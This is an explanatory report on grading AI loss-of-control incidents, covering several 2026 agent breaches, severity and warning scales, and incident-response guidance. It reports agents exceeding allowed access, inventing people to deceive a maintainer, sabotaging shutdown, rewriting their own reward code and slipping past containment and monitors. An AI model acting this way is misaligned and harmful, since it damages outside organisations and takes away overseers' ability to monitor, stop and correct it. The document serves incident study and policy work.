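That same month, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, and records 19 such actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These counts don't give reliable rates, since most of the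 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it reports that some actions had limited effects. It also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

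The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th, at most about three days after the activity began. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They later worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agent had left there.

Nobody has published a loss figure, but the actual loss was probably little more than staff time. If the project had accepted the code and each affected computer had cost $1,000 to clean, the code would have had to reach 1.4 million computers to pass the threshold. The grade covers only actual harm, so this hypothetical loss doesn't count. The event is a Deviation, with high confidence about the harm.

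It is less clear whether this was a loss of control, because AISI had given the agents a lot of freedom. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so no agent escaped from anything. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the intended scope. When staff did intervene, the runs stopped.

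By a strict test, then, nobody had tried to direct these agents and failed. But the challenge had a scope, and deceiving a volunteer programmer was well outside it. Some agents also did this in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. "Deviation, arguably a minor loss of control" seems a fair grade. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent understood that its actions were real. It intends to have METR review the incident, and it would be good to grade the incident again when that review is published.

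### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried to get information from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent still gained access to non-public files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The access was unauthorised because the portal had refused requests, even though nobody at OpenAI had mentioned this portal in advance.

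The agent got aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. It also read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, deleted data or kept access. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", while Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". These remarks are compatible, since Marles was describing the harm and Albanese the conduct.

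Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents that the government later released to parliament. The agent entered the portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern time. (Some accounts say 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.) OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed a government address for security tips on 10 September. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email the next day, 84 days after the breach.

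The agent's access seems to have ended before anyone looked, so "ended before detection" is a better entry than a time to containment, which would be misleading. The weakness in the portal was still there, and OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days while the agency did not.

The costs include a taskforce, a forensic investigation and moving the portal's data to a newer platform, but no total exists. For comparison, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian data breaches, including the theft of 9.7 million people's records from the insurer Medibank in 2022. At about $144 a person, a breach of that size would cost $1.4 billion. No one has found that the Medicare agent took personal records, so the event is a Deviation with fairly high confidence. It would make sense to grade the event again when the government's investigation reports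 its findings, which could change the grade.

### The five events side by side

| Event | Loss | Delay before detection | Time to containment | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database deletion, 2025 | No figure; would need 38 years of work by 100 engineers | Not recorded by Stix and colleagues | Not recorded, but simple | Deviation, high confidence |
| Operator purchase, 2025 | One order | Not recorded by Stix and colleagues | Nothing further to stop | Deviation, high confidence |
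| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | No figure; perhaps $5 million to $200 million | 11 days, or 72 from the first attempt in May | 1 day for the first measures, 10 for the last copy of the model | Deviation, medium confidence |
| AISI test runs, 2026 | No figure; probably staff time | Up to 3 days | About 1 hour | Deviation, high confidence |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | No figure; no personal records known to be involved | Up to 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for the agency | Ended before detection | Deviation, fairly high confidence |

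All five get the same grade. This is awkward for a scale meant to separate events, because an unwanted purchase and an attack by 700 agents call for different levels of concern. Other incidents of 2026 would also get this grade. Hindustan Times describes one in which Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, so no loss occurred.

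The Apollo scale's thresholds are national emergency and extinction, so it is of little use for sorting real incidents. A scale based on failed safeguards would immediately separate the Hugging Face intrusion from the shopping error.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has a five-level warning scale, starting from 0, that does part of this grading. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three incidents from that summer, including AISI's, at Level 2. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, also from IST, describes Level 1 as signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 as isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. A Level 2 event can also be a Deviation, because IST's scale tracks how strong the evidence of danger has become, while the scale that includes Deviation tracks how much damage an event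 did.

### Easy to stop, slow to see

In all three cases from 2026, detection took far longer than the first steps to stop the agents. AISI needed about an hour to end activity that may have gone on for three days. OpenAI began containment a day after it was alerted, but the alert came 11 days late. No one knew about the Medicare agent's activity until weeks after it had finished.

The Apollo scale doesn't measure this delay, since an unnoticed event can still be easy to stop. The delay raises the cost if it lets the damage grow, but an agent that reads files unnoticed for two months may cost no more than one that reads them for a minute.

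The delay still matters because it shows how much time an agent had to do more damage. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after they first ran code there, roughly 15 times as long. In that time, the damage was limited mostly by Hugging Face's own security team and the agents' goal of doing well on a test, neither of which OpenAI controlled. Agents trying to destroy data would have had the same amount of time.

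The delay before an incident is noticed is better written next to the grade than counted in it. The usual reason given is that delay depends on the operator's monitoring and not on the AI system, but this is a weak reason, because persistence also depends on the defences people have prepared. A better reason is that counting delay would rank the Medicare incident above the Hugging Face one, although it did much less harm and involved a single agent. An official who reads "Deviation, unseen for up to 54 days" can see both that the harm was small and that the monitoring failed.

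The record should specify whose delay it measures. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, whereas Australian government systems never detected theirs, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Sometimes the operator knows about an incident and tells nobody. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. According to unnamed employees, people at the company had known for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Quick detection by a company does little to help the owner of an affected website if the company doesn't tell them.

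Delay also affects which events can appear in a table like the one above. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face incident led it to search through old runs. Companies that haven't searched theirs may have similar cases in their logs, and agents that hid their tracks well are the least likely to be found. The longest delay among known incidents may therefore be much shorter than the longest that has occurred.

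### Were these losses of control?

Stuart Russell said in his November talk that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", and he expects similar events could easily occur in financial markets. OpenAI's report supports the substance of his claim, since agents obtained administrator control over part of its research systems. The report doesn't give the share of the company's computers involved, so "a big chunk" is Russell's description.

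Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about runaway AI, read the same incidents differently. The Indian Express reports that they admit companies have applied basic controls less well than they expected and agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. But they don't accept that humans are losing control of AI, because the agents were still trying to complete tasks that people had given them, people could intervene, and there is little sign so far of agents with lasting goals of their own.

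The point about goals is well supported. METR and Redwood found that the agents were mostly trying to pass the test and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objects to words such as "rogue" and "scheming" because they assume an intention that the behaviour may not establish. AISI is also cautious about saying what its agent believed, but it observed deception that nobody had asked for and considers this new.

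The claim that people could intervene is only partly true of the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had the means to stop its agents throughout, but it didn't know it needed to until 19 July. OpenAI kept control if control requires only the means to stop a system, but lost it for at least 11 days if control also requires knowing what the system is doing. The second definition seems closer to what people ordinarily mean.

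The Indian Express says a stronger claim would need agents that pursue their own goals, resist attempts to stop them, or repeatedly break through controls meant to contain them. The Hugging Face agents don't meet the first condition. There is little evidence for the second, although agents did regain access after OpenAI's repairs. The third fits fairly well, since agents got past OpenAI's limits in May, in June and twice in July. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that these controls were weak, and that only the defeat of serious ones would show that capable systems are hard to contain. Most of the remaining disagreement is about this point. The incidents show what agents do when containment is poor, but not how the same agents would fare against good containment.

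Petra Molnar, a lawyer at York University in Canada, adds to the objection that the label can excuse companies. She argues that companies call a system autonomous when the harm is spectacular and a mere tool when the harm is mundane, and that both descriptions shift responsibility away from them. A grader who writes "OpenAI lost control of its agents for 11 days" assigns responsibility more clearly than one who writes "agents went rogue", while still agreeing with Russell that control was lost.

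### What the Loss of Control Observatory counts

The public figures that sound most alarming come from the Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI supports. Since November 2025 it has collected reports about AI systems that people post on X. According to Profile, it records a case when a model shows signs of deliberate deception, manipulation or getting round safety rules. It had recorded more than 1,600 such incidents in 2026 by late summer. The July total passed 300 and was nearly double June's, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

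Cases are counted for how the model behaved, regardless of the harm that followed. The count includes the gym agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list, then apologised but could not put the person back. Profile notes that most of the cases caused no catastrophic harm, although the share of serious ones is growing. The 1,600 cases would have to cost an average of $875,000 each to equal one event at the national risk threshold, far more than the cost of losing a place on a gym waiting list.

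Because the reports come from posts on X, the totals also depend on how many people use agents, how many of those people post there, and how interesting the subject seems that week. The July total may have risen partly because agents behaved worse, and partly because OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July led users to recognise and share behaviour they would once have ignored. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these totals without knowing how many tasks agents performed in June and July.

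The method also tends to miss the most serious events. All three of the 2026 cases in the table involved agents that OpenAI or AISI was running internally, so ordinary users could not see them and complain. A company could lose control of hundreds of agents, and the observatory's total would not change until the company disclosed it.

The observatory is more useful for showing that such behaviour occurs outside tests, which laboratory reports can't show. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which runs the observatory, says some people believe the behaviour occurs only in tests, while the observatory has collected worrying signs of it in wide use. Users' posts are reasonable evidence for that. To show how many of the cases were serious, someone would have to grade each one and decide what counts as a single case. The OECD database has one entry for all of July's incidents,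 and AISI's ten bad runs could count as one incident, ten or 19.

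## Whether the grades are also phases of one process

The three grades can be read as a timeline in which an AI system first slips out of control, then people struggle to contain it, and finally they lose control of it permanently. On that reading, every case in the Loss of Control Observatory is a step towards catastrophe, however little harm it did. The grades can also be read as sorting outcomes only by severity, much as doctors sort burns by depth, where a first-degree burn isn't usually the early stage of a third-degree one.

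The definitions mention harm and containment but no order of events, which supports the second reading. The first reading still has some basis, because a small event can grow into a large one or be a sign that a different, larger event is coming.

### Five events on one grid

The grid below sets grades against phases. The database deletion is real, and the trading system is the invented one that lost $5 billion in an hour. The other three events are also invented:

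- A spreading program does $1 million of damage before anyone notices it, and $3 billion by the time people remove it.
- In the permanent takeover, AI systems that anyone could have switched off gain control of every off switch on the same night, and nobody ever gets one back.
- In the sudden extinction, everyone dies before anyone knows that something is wrong.

| | Before detection | During containment | Afterwards |
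|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | Sudden extinction | Permanent takeover | Permanent takeover |
| **Bounded** | Trading system | Trading system, spreading program | Trading system, spreading program |
| **Deviation** | Database deletion, spreading program, permanent takeover | Database deletion | Database deletion |

From left to right, the database deletion starts and ends as a Deviation. The spreading program rises by one grade and stops there. The takeover goes from Deviation to Strict without passing through a stage at which people could contain it at great cost. The extinction has only one phase.

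The trading system's losses started small, so in a sense it also began as a Deviation. But if it lost money at a steady rate, its losses passed $1.4 billion after about 17 minutes, long before the alert reached its operators, so nobody could have graded the event any lower.

The grid uses the grades that an observer with all the facts would give. Officials during the takeover would still have to grade it "Bounded" as long as anyone could act against the systems.

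### Cascading and creeping losses

Some remarks by Stix and colleagues suggest that the grades are stages of one process, though they never claim this. They note that a scenario can cascade from one grade to another, which is one reason they find exact borders hard to draw. They also say that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine," which again suggests a sequence.

A cascade happens within one event, as when losses from the spreading program grow from $1 million to $3 billion. A canary is a separate event that reveals a danger elsewhere. The database deletion could be a canary even though it ended the same day, because an agent that ignores an explicit instruction might do so again with access to something more important. An investigator can find a cascade by following one event's losses over time, but has to compare many events to show that one of them was a canary.

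Stix and colleagues also describe loss of control as a "creeping problem". It may be hard to tell when people lose control, especially in advance, and society could already be on course for a Bounded or Strict event that has done no damage yet, such as when an AI system is still accumulating resources. Someone who grades events by their damage would find nothing to grade, although the decisive change might already have happened.

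### Damage that doubles every three days

A grade can lag far behind an event. Suppose an AI system has caused $1 million of damage and the total doubles every three days.

| Day | Total damage | Apollo score | Grade by harm done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | 41 | Deviation |
| 15 | $32 million | 51 | Deviation |
| 30 | $1.02 billion | 61 | Deviation |
| 45 | $33 billion | 71 | Bounded |
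| 60 | $1.05 trillion | 82 | Bounded |

The total damage has to grow 1,400-fold to reach the national risk threshold of $1.4 billion, which takes about 10.5 doublings, or 31 days. "Deviation" would be the correct grade in every daily report for the first month. Thirty days after crossing the threshold, the damage would be about $1.4 trillion.

In practice the lag would be longer, because loss figures take time to collect. If they arrive a week late, the true damage is about five times the latest figure. On the day the damage passed $1.4 billion, officials would see a figure of about $280 million.

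The score gives more warning than the grade, since it climbs by about 2 points every three days from the start. A grader can also estimate the time left before the border:

days left = doubling time × log2($1.4 billion / damage so far)

On day 15, this gives 3 × log2(44), or about 16 days. The estimate is fragile, because a few early loss figures are rarely enough to establish a doubling time, and damage that spreads from target to target slows as targets run out. If the damage doubled every four days, it would reach the threshold in 42 days instead of 31. Even so, "Deviation, doubling every three or four days" is a much better report than "Deviation" alone.

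The persistence condition can also reduce the lag. If the operators find on the second day that they can't stop the system with the controls they have, the event is immediately Bounded for persistence, about a month before it would be for severity. The lag is worst for events that seem easy to stop before anyone has tried.

### How a state of vulnerability leads to loss of control

Stix and colleagues do describe a process with phases, in a separate part of their report, but its phases aren't the grades.

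The process starts with pressure to deploy. As AI systems become more capable, companies and governments gain more by giving them important work, wider access and more freedom to act. A cautious organisation might hold back at first, but competitors that don't will push it to follow. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to wear down any initial limits.

The result is a *state of vulnerability*, in which a trigger is enough to cause loss of control. The term also covers AI systems that lack the necessary access or capability but could get them without human help. People can create this state by choice, such as by putting a system they misunderstand in charge of a power grid. An AI system can also create it by bypassing its limits. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did this on a small scale by gaining access nobody had given them.

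A trigger, which Stix and colleagues call a catalyst, comes next. It can be either misalignment, where the system pursues goals that people didn't intend, or a plain malfunction. Their example of a malfunction comes from the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which explained the word "distribute" when users asked about one very rare string of text. Neither a vulnerable society nor a trigger is enough alone, and the paper compares them to a powder keg and a spark.

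After the trigger, loss of control either happens at once or is "suspended", meaning it hasn't happened yet. Safeguards might be holding the system back, or the system might still be gathering resources, and people may not know which. Whenever the system's abilities, access or task change, the risk changes, so a system that was safe in one job may not be safe in the next.

A state of vulnerability has no grade, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The loss that follows can be Bounded or Strict, and under the model it can happen without an earlier Deviation or Bounded event.

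Barrett and colleagues describe a similar pattern in safety engineering, drawing on Nancy Leveson, whose accident model underlies their paper, to explain how controls decay. An organisation becomes complacent after a long run without accidents, or its staff keep an outdated picture of how the system works. Weaknesses build up until some event exposes several of them at once. Leveson warns investigators against addressing only that final event, since the decay that made it dangerous would remain. The weaknesses she describes are in the organisation's controls, whereas a state of vulnerability also depends on what the AI system can do. But she gives a good reason to study the time before a trigger, when there is not yet any harm to grade.

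### Whether society can avoid it for good

Stix and colleagues conclude, without giving a probability, that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice" and argue that even if researchers solved misalignment, avoiding the threat would require AI systems to run without a single serious malfunction for as long as anyone used them. Nobody could prove in advance that the systems would do so, because nobody can foresee every malfunction.

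Repeated small risks do add up. If the chance of a loss of control were 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be 37 percent, and the chance of getting through 500 years would be under 1 percent. But this assumes that the risk never falls. If it started at 1 percent and halved every year, the chance of avoiding a loss of control forever would be about 98 percent. (Both rates are invented.)

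The conclusion therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than use expands. If the number of risky deployments doubles each year, the risk per deployment has to fall by more than half each year to bring the total down. Commercial aviation has managed something similar, with fatal accidents becoming rarer since the 1970s even as flights multiplied. But airlines could learn from crashes and try again, which would not be possible after a Strict loss of control.

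The argument also has a gap between "some malfunction will happen" and "a malfunction will cause loss of control". The glitch with the word "distribute" would be unlikely to cause billions in damage even in a system that ran a power grid. Stix and colleagues close the gap by defining the state of vulnerability as one in which a trigger is enough. If any malfunction is enough, disaster is hard to avoid, but it's much less clear that society will ever become so fragile. If only certain rare malfunctions are enough, society may well reach that state, but could remain in it for a long time without harm.

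Stix and colleagues' account of suspension has a similar problem. They define suspended loss of control as a loss that will happen later, but then advise society to keep it suspended permanently, which would mean it never happens. The advice makes sense only if "suspended" means that a loss *could* happen, in which case people might avoid one for good. They accept this possibility when they write that robust safeguards could, at least in theory, maintain the suspension.

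The argument still supports a weaker claim, that nobody can guarantee safety once powerful systems have wide access. This doesn't show that a disaster is likely, but it is enough for their practical advice, which openly rests on the precautionary principle that people should prepare for a disaster as if it were coming when they can't rule it out.

The model also leaves out loss of control without a malfunction, which Stix and colleagues consider implausible. People can lose control without any trigger if they hand over decisions to systems that work exactly as intended and later find that they can't take those decisions back.

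### Sudden and slow paths

Loss of control can happen suddenly (decisive) or slowly (accumulative). Barrett and colleagues trace this contrast partly to a 2025 paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. They also cite *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, as an example of the concern that humanity could lose power little by little as society comes to depend on AI.

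Of these two versions of the slow path, accumulative loss eventually produces an incident to grade because it ends with a trigger, but gradual disempowerment may never produce one.

IST recounts a similar pair of stories by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems that seek influence cause a sudden breakdown that nobody can recover from. The other, which he calls "going out with a whimper", is a slow catastrophe in which people become unable to compete with the systems.

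A hypothetical ministry shows why the slow path is hard to grade. In its first year with an AI system that drafts the budget, officials check every line. By the third year they check only the totals, and by the sixth nobody is left who has written a budget by hand. In the ninth year, a new minister wants to cut a programme. She could order the cut, but nobody can tell her what else would change, so she leaves the draft alone.

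A grader would get stuck on the first step of the procedure used for the incidents of 2025 and 2026, writing down what people had authorised, because here they authorised everything. There is also no onset or detection to record, and no loss to add up, because the budgets may even be better than before. The ministry could probably still recover in the ninth year by hiring and training people, at some cost. If every ministry, bank and court in the country did the same, recovery might be impossible, and nobody could identify the day it became so.

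People might also see the problem and still not act. Barrett and colleagues list dependence as a cause of failed control, meaning that those in charge know they should switch off or restrict a system, but doing so would reduce revenue, disrupt services or upset powerful interests. They also warn that organisations relax safety rules after a quiet period, mistaking luck for proof that the rules were unnecessary. Many years with no incidents worse than a Deviation could encourage that mistake.

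IST offers the Soviet Union as a historical parallel. Its citizens gradually gave up control of property and speech to the party, and the leadership came to run the system mainly to preserve it. The parallel is loose, since the Bolsheviks took power by force within days and the party eventually lost power. On the Apollo scale, the Soviet case would be an enormous Bounded event. Still, it shows that people can lose control of something they built while it continues to function, and that most of those who allowed the loss can die before it ends.

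On the sudden path, by contrast, the event is obvious but may be over before anyone has chosen a grade. Grading works best between the two extremes, for events that have a clear beginning and unfold slowly enough to follow.

### Evidence that small failures foretell large ones

If Deviations reliably came before worse events, graders could treat them as an early phase even though they aren't defined as one. Three works from 2026 are relevant, but none directly tests whether they do come first.

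The review by Uuk and colleagues is the broadest, covering 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (copying itself without help). They rate loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the outcome is. Six of the eight properties get the same rating. The evidence on replication conflicts, and the evidence on situational awareness (whether a model understands its own circumstances) leans against it. No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use.

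One experiment in the review addresses the question fairly directly. Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that gave them increasing opportunity to cheat. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which they had not been trained to do. This happened in fewer than 1 percent of trials, but it continued after the researchers retrained the models not to cheat in the milder ways. In this experiment, small misbehaviour led to more serious misbehaviour, but the researchers had built the sequence deliberately, and Uuk and colleagues point out that ordinary training may not produce anything like it.

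The review describes the step from ordinary autonomous work to dangerous abilities as "plausible but unvalidated". A model that can complete long programming tasks alone might also be able to carry out a dangerous project, but the studies didn't test this. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, before the break-ins of 2026. The review also leaves out passive loss of control, so it provides no evidence about the slow path.

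IST's warning system borrows a method from intelligence agencies. An *indicator* is a behaviour that could in theory signal a coming loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence of that behaviour. IST lists seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation
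- drift, in which a model gradually becomes less aligned.

It reports signs of all seven. For example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials run by Palisade Research.

IST's levels look much more like phases than the Apollo grades do. At Level 3, incidents in real use show consistent patterns, or two indicators appear in the same system. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm and cases that combine three or more indicators. By Level 5, people's controls have failed and their corrections don't work. The order is sensible, but IST chose it, and nobody has observed the world move through all the levels in turn. Analysts watching for an invasion can study how earlier invasions began, whereas IST wrote in February 2026 that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. IST also warns that dangerous systems may already be in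 wide use by Level 4, so even if the order is correct, the clearest warning might come too late.

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 traces that outsiders might use to detect a loss of control. The experts had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most advanced models. Among behavioural signs, they considered odd outputs the most reliable, such as an agent doing far more than its task required or using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. The researchers call the observatory's cases "precursor behaviours", which implies that these behaviours come before a loss of control. But they also say that nobody has confirmed a real loss of control, so the term reflects only what they expect. They admit that the lack of confirmed cases also kept them from validating their framework.

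The lack of large events so far doesn't prove that small ones are harmless, either. If none of the observatory's roughly 1,600 cases from 2026 grew into a national-level event, the data still can't comfortably exclude a rate as high as about 1 in 530. This limit comes from a common statistical rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of cases. At 11 new cases a day, that rate would mean a national-level event about every seven weeks. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that someone followed each of them to its end. Neither is true, so the real uncertainty is larger.

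Accident research gives some indirect support for early warnings. Barrett and colleagues describe audits and checks on system changes as sources of "weak signals" that people can detect before control fails. But investigators usually find such signals by working backwards from an accident. They rarely study organisations that had the same weaknesses but no accident, so they can't tell how often a weak signal is a false alarm.

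The evidence justifies keeping records of Deviations and looking for their causes, but it doesn't justify telling the public that a Deviation is the first stage of a catastrophe.

### Data that would settle the question

Stix and colleagues list it among their open research questions which Deviations are warning shots, and how far anyone can extrapolate from them. Better records could answer part of this within a few years:

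- *Complete counts.* Companies would log small failures inside their own laboratories as well as in public use, along with the number of tasks their agents performed, which the observatory's totals lack.
- *Follow-up.* Someone would check, perhaps after one year and again after three, whether the same model, fault or company had gone on to cause a larger event.
- *Comparison.* Researchers would follow similar systems that had no small failures. Warnings are useful only if serious events are more common among the systems that gave them.
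- *Predictions made in advance.* Graders would record which Deviations they considered warnings before anyone knew the outcome, so that hindsight couldn't make every one of them look obvious.

Researchers should not wait for enough Bounded events to do the statistics. They could instead use lower thresholds, and test whether faults that cost $10,000 predict ones that cost $1 million, and whether those predict ones that cost $100 million. A clear pattern across these steps would make it more likely that the pattern continues past $1.4 billion, though the largest failures could have different causes. If small failures did not predict larger ones even at these lower thresholds, the case for treating them as an early phase would be very weak.

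To test the connection more directly, researchers could measure how often different models break minor rules when they have little access. They could then give the same models much more access in a sealed environment and see whether the models that broke rules most often also do the most damage. The environment would have to be better sealed than the ones that failed in 2026, and realistic enough that the models did not detect that it was a test.

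None of this would help with the slow path, which may have no failures to count. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for institutional drift in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which they rate as easy to obtain but only moderately useful. A more direct measure would be a yearly drill in which an organisation switches off an AI system for a day and records what its staff can still do. This would measure loss of control even if there had been no incidents. For example, the invented ministry might need an hour to produce a rough budget by hand in its second year and a week in its fifth, and be unable to do it at all in its eighth.

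## Matching the response to the grade

A grade is useful only if it changes how people respond. It should determine who is in charge, how fast they act, whom they tell, and what they must show before the system runs again. A misbehaving agent should be stopped first, whatever the grade. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The first stop therefore has to be automatic, or the person on duty has to be allowed to order it without approval.

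The division of work in the table is a proposal, not an existing rule. Bounded events get three rows because a disaster that is already over needs different people from a nuisance that nobody can remove.

| Grade | Who is in charge | How fast they act | Whom they tell | What they show before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The operator's incident team | Stop the agent at once and find out within a day what it touched | Anyone whose systems it touched, and a government body that collects reports | The repaired controls would have stopped this event |
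| Bounded, for persistence only | A national authority that can coordinate hosting firms and police | Within days, or hours if the system is spreading | Everyone who may be hosting it, and other governments | No copy has appeared for an agreed period |
| Bounded, for severity only | A regulator, since the danger has passed | Within weeks, for a full inquiry | The people harmed, and the public | Outside reviewers have confirmed the cause and the repair |
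| Bounded, on both counts | The national government, with the operator's engineers | Within hours | The public and other governments | Both of the above, with the government's consent |

### Deviations and the US guidance

All five of the real incidents graded earlier were Deviations, and US agencies have now written detailed instructions for events like them. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. "Super intelligence" here means AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order told agencies to use the term in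 official communications.

The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The National Law Review distinguishes control incidents, which originate with the AI system, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking. For example, an agent could move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

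These definitions don't require a minimum loss, so the intrusion into Hugging Face is a control incident as well as a Deviation. The OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email but never ran them would probably count as a near-miss. The operator must still judge what is "significant", and an unwanted purchase of one item might or might not qualify.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
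|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Give agents only the access a task needs, and expect them to find and exploit mistakes in the setup |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Plant "canaries", or decoys, that reveal when an agent has left its bounds |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Stop the affected runs automatically, revoke the passwords and keys the agent used, and look for hidden ways back in |
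| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before resuming | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target |

The seventh practice matters most for a Deviation, because the usual mistake after a small incident is to restart too soon. OpenAI restarted too soon in July 2026, and agents reached the internet again the next day. A replay might have exposed the gap. But a replay only shows that the old route is closed, and a capable agent may find another. The agencies also recommend checking before any restart that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or teach the model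 to hide that behaviour better.

Senior leaders have to be satisfied with the risk before runs start or resume, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That gives the decision to people with enough authority to delay a product. They also lose the most from a delay, which is a good reason to follow the agencies' further advice and bring in independent auditors.

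The agencies list severity scoring among the preparations, along with drills and channels through which outsiders can report problems. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, operators should always stop the affected agent and, if the incident is serious enough, also pause the training or testing of similar agents. A score based on money would not help much with that decision, because nearly every incident so far would get the same low score. The number and quality of the safeguards that failed would be a better guide. Similar agents on other systems may be safe if the agent only got past one faulty filter, but probably not if it defeated three independent controls.

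Stopping one machine may not be enough either, because agents often work through several tools and online services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's workshop therefore wanted more attention to revoking an agent's credentials.

### What the guidance offers the organisations harmed

Agents got into the systems of Hugging Face and Services Australia, neither of which was training or testing those agents. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that NIST's guidance is written for the laboratories and leaves such victims exposed. The co-founder counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party.

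The objection is partly right. The agencies tell laboratories to notify affected organisations and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But the guidance gives the victims little to do except receive this information. For example, it tells laboratories to revoke credentials "under the organization's control", so an outside company has to find and cancel any access that the agent obtained in the company's systems. The company can't do this until it learns of the incident.

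Late notice also leads to lost evidence. Companies typically keep access logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar, and OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal arrived 84 days after the breach. An organisation with ordinary settings would have had six days to save its records. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, by which time ordinary logs would have been gone. The TechRadar writer sells security services and so benefits when companies buy more of them, but keeping logs longer costs little and the dates support the advice.

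Even a Deviation should lead to prompt notice to the victim, because often only the victim can check whether the operator is right that the harm was small. OpenAI could see which requests its agent sent to the portal, but its own records didn't show everything those requests did on the server.

### Emergency preparedness for Bounded events

A Bounded event needs a different response because either the operator has failed to stop it or it has already caused losses on a national scale. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied how governments and companies could prepare. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in developers' safety frameworks.

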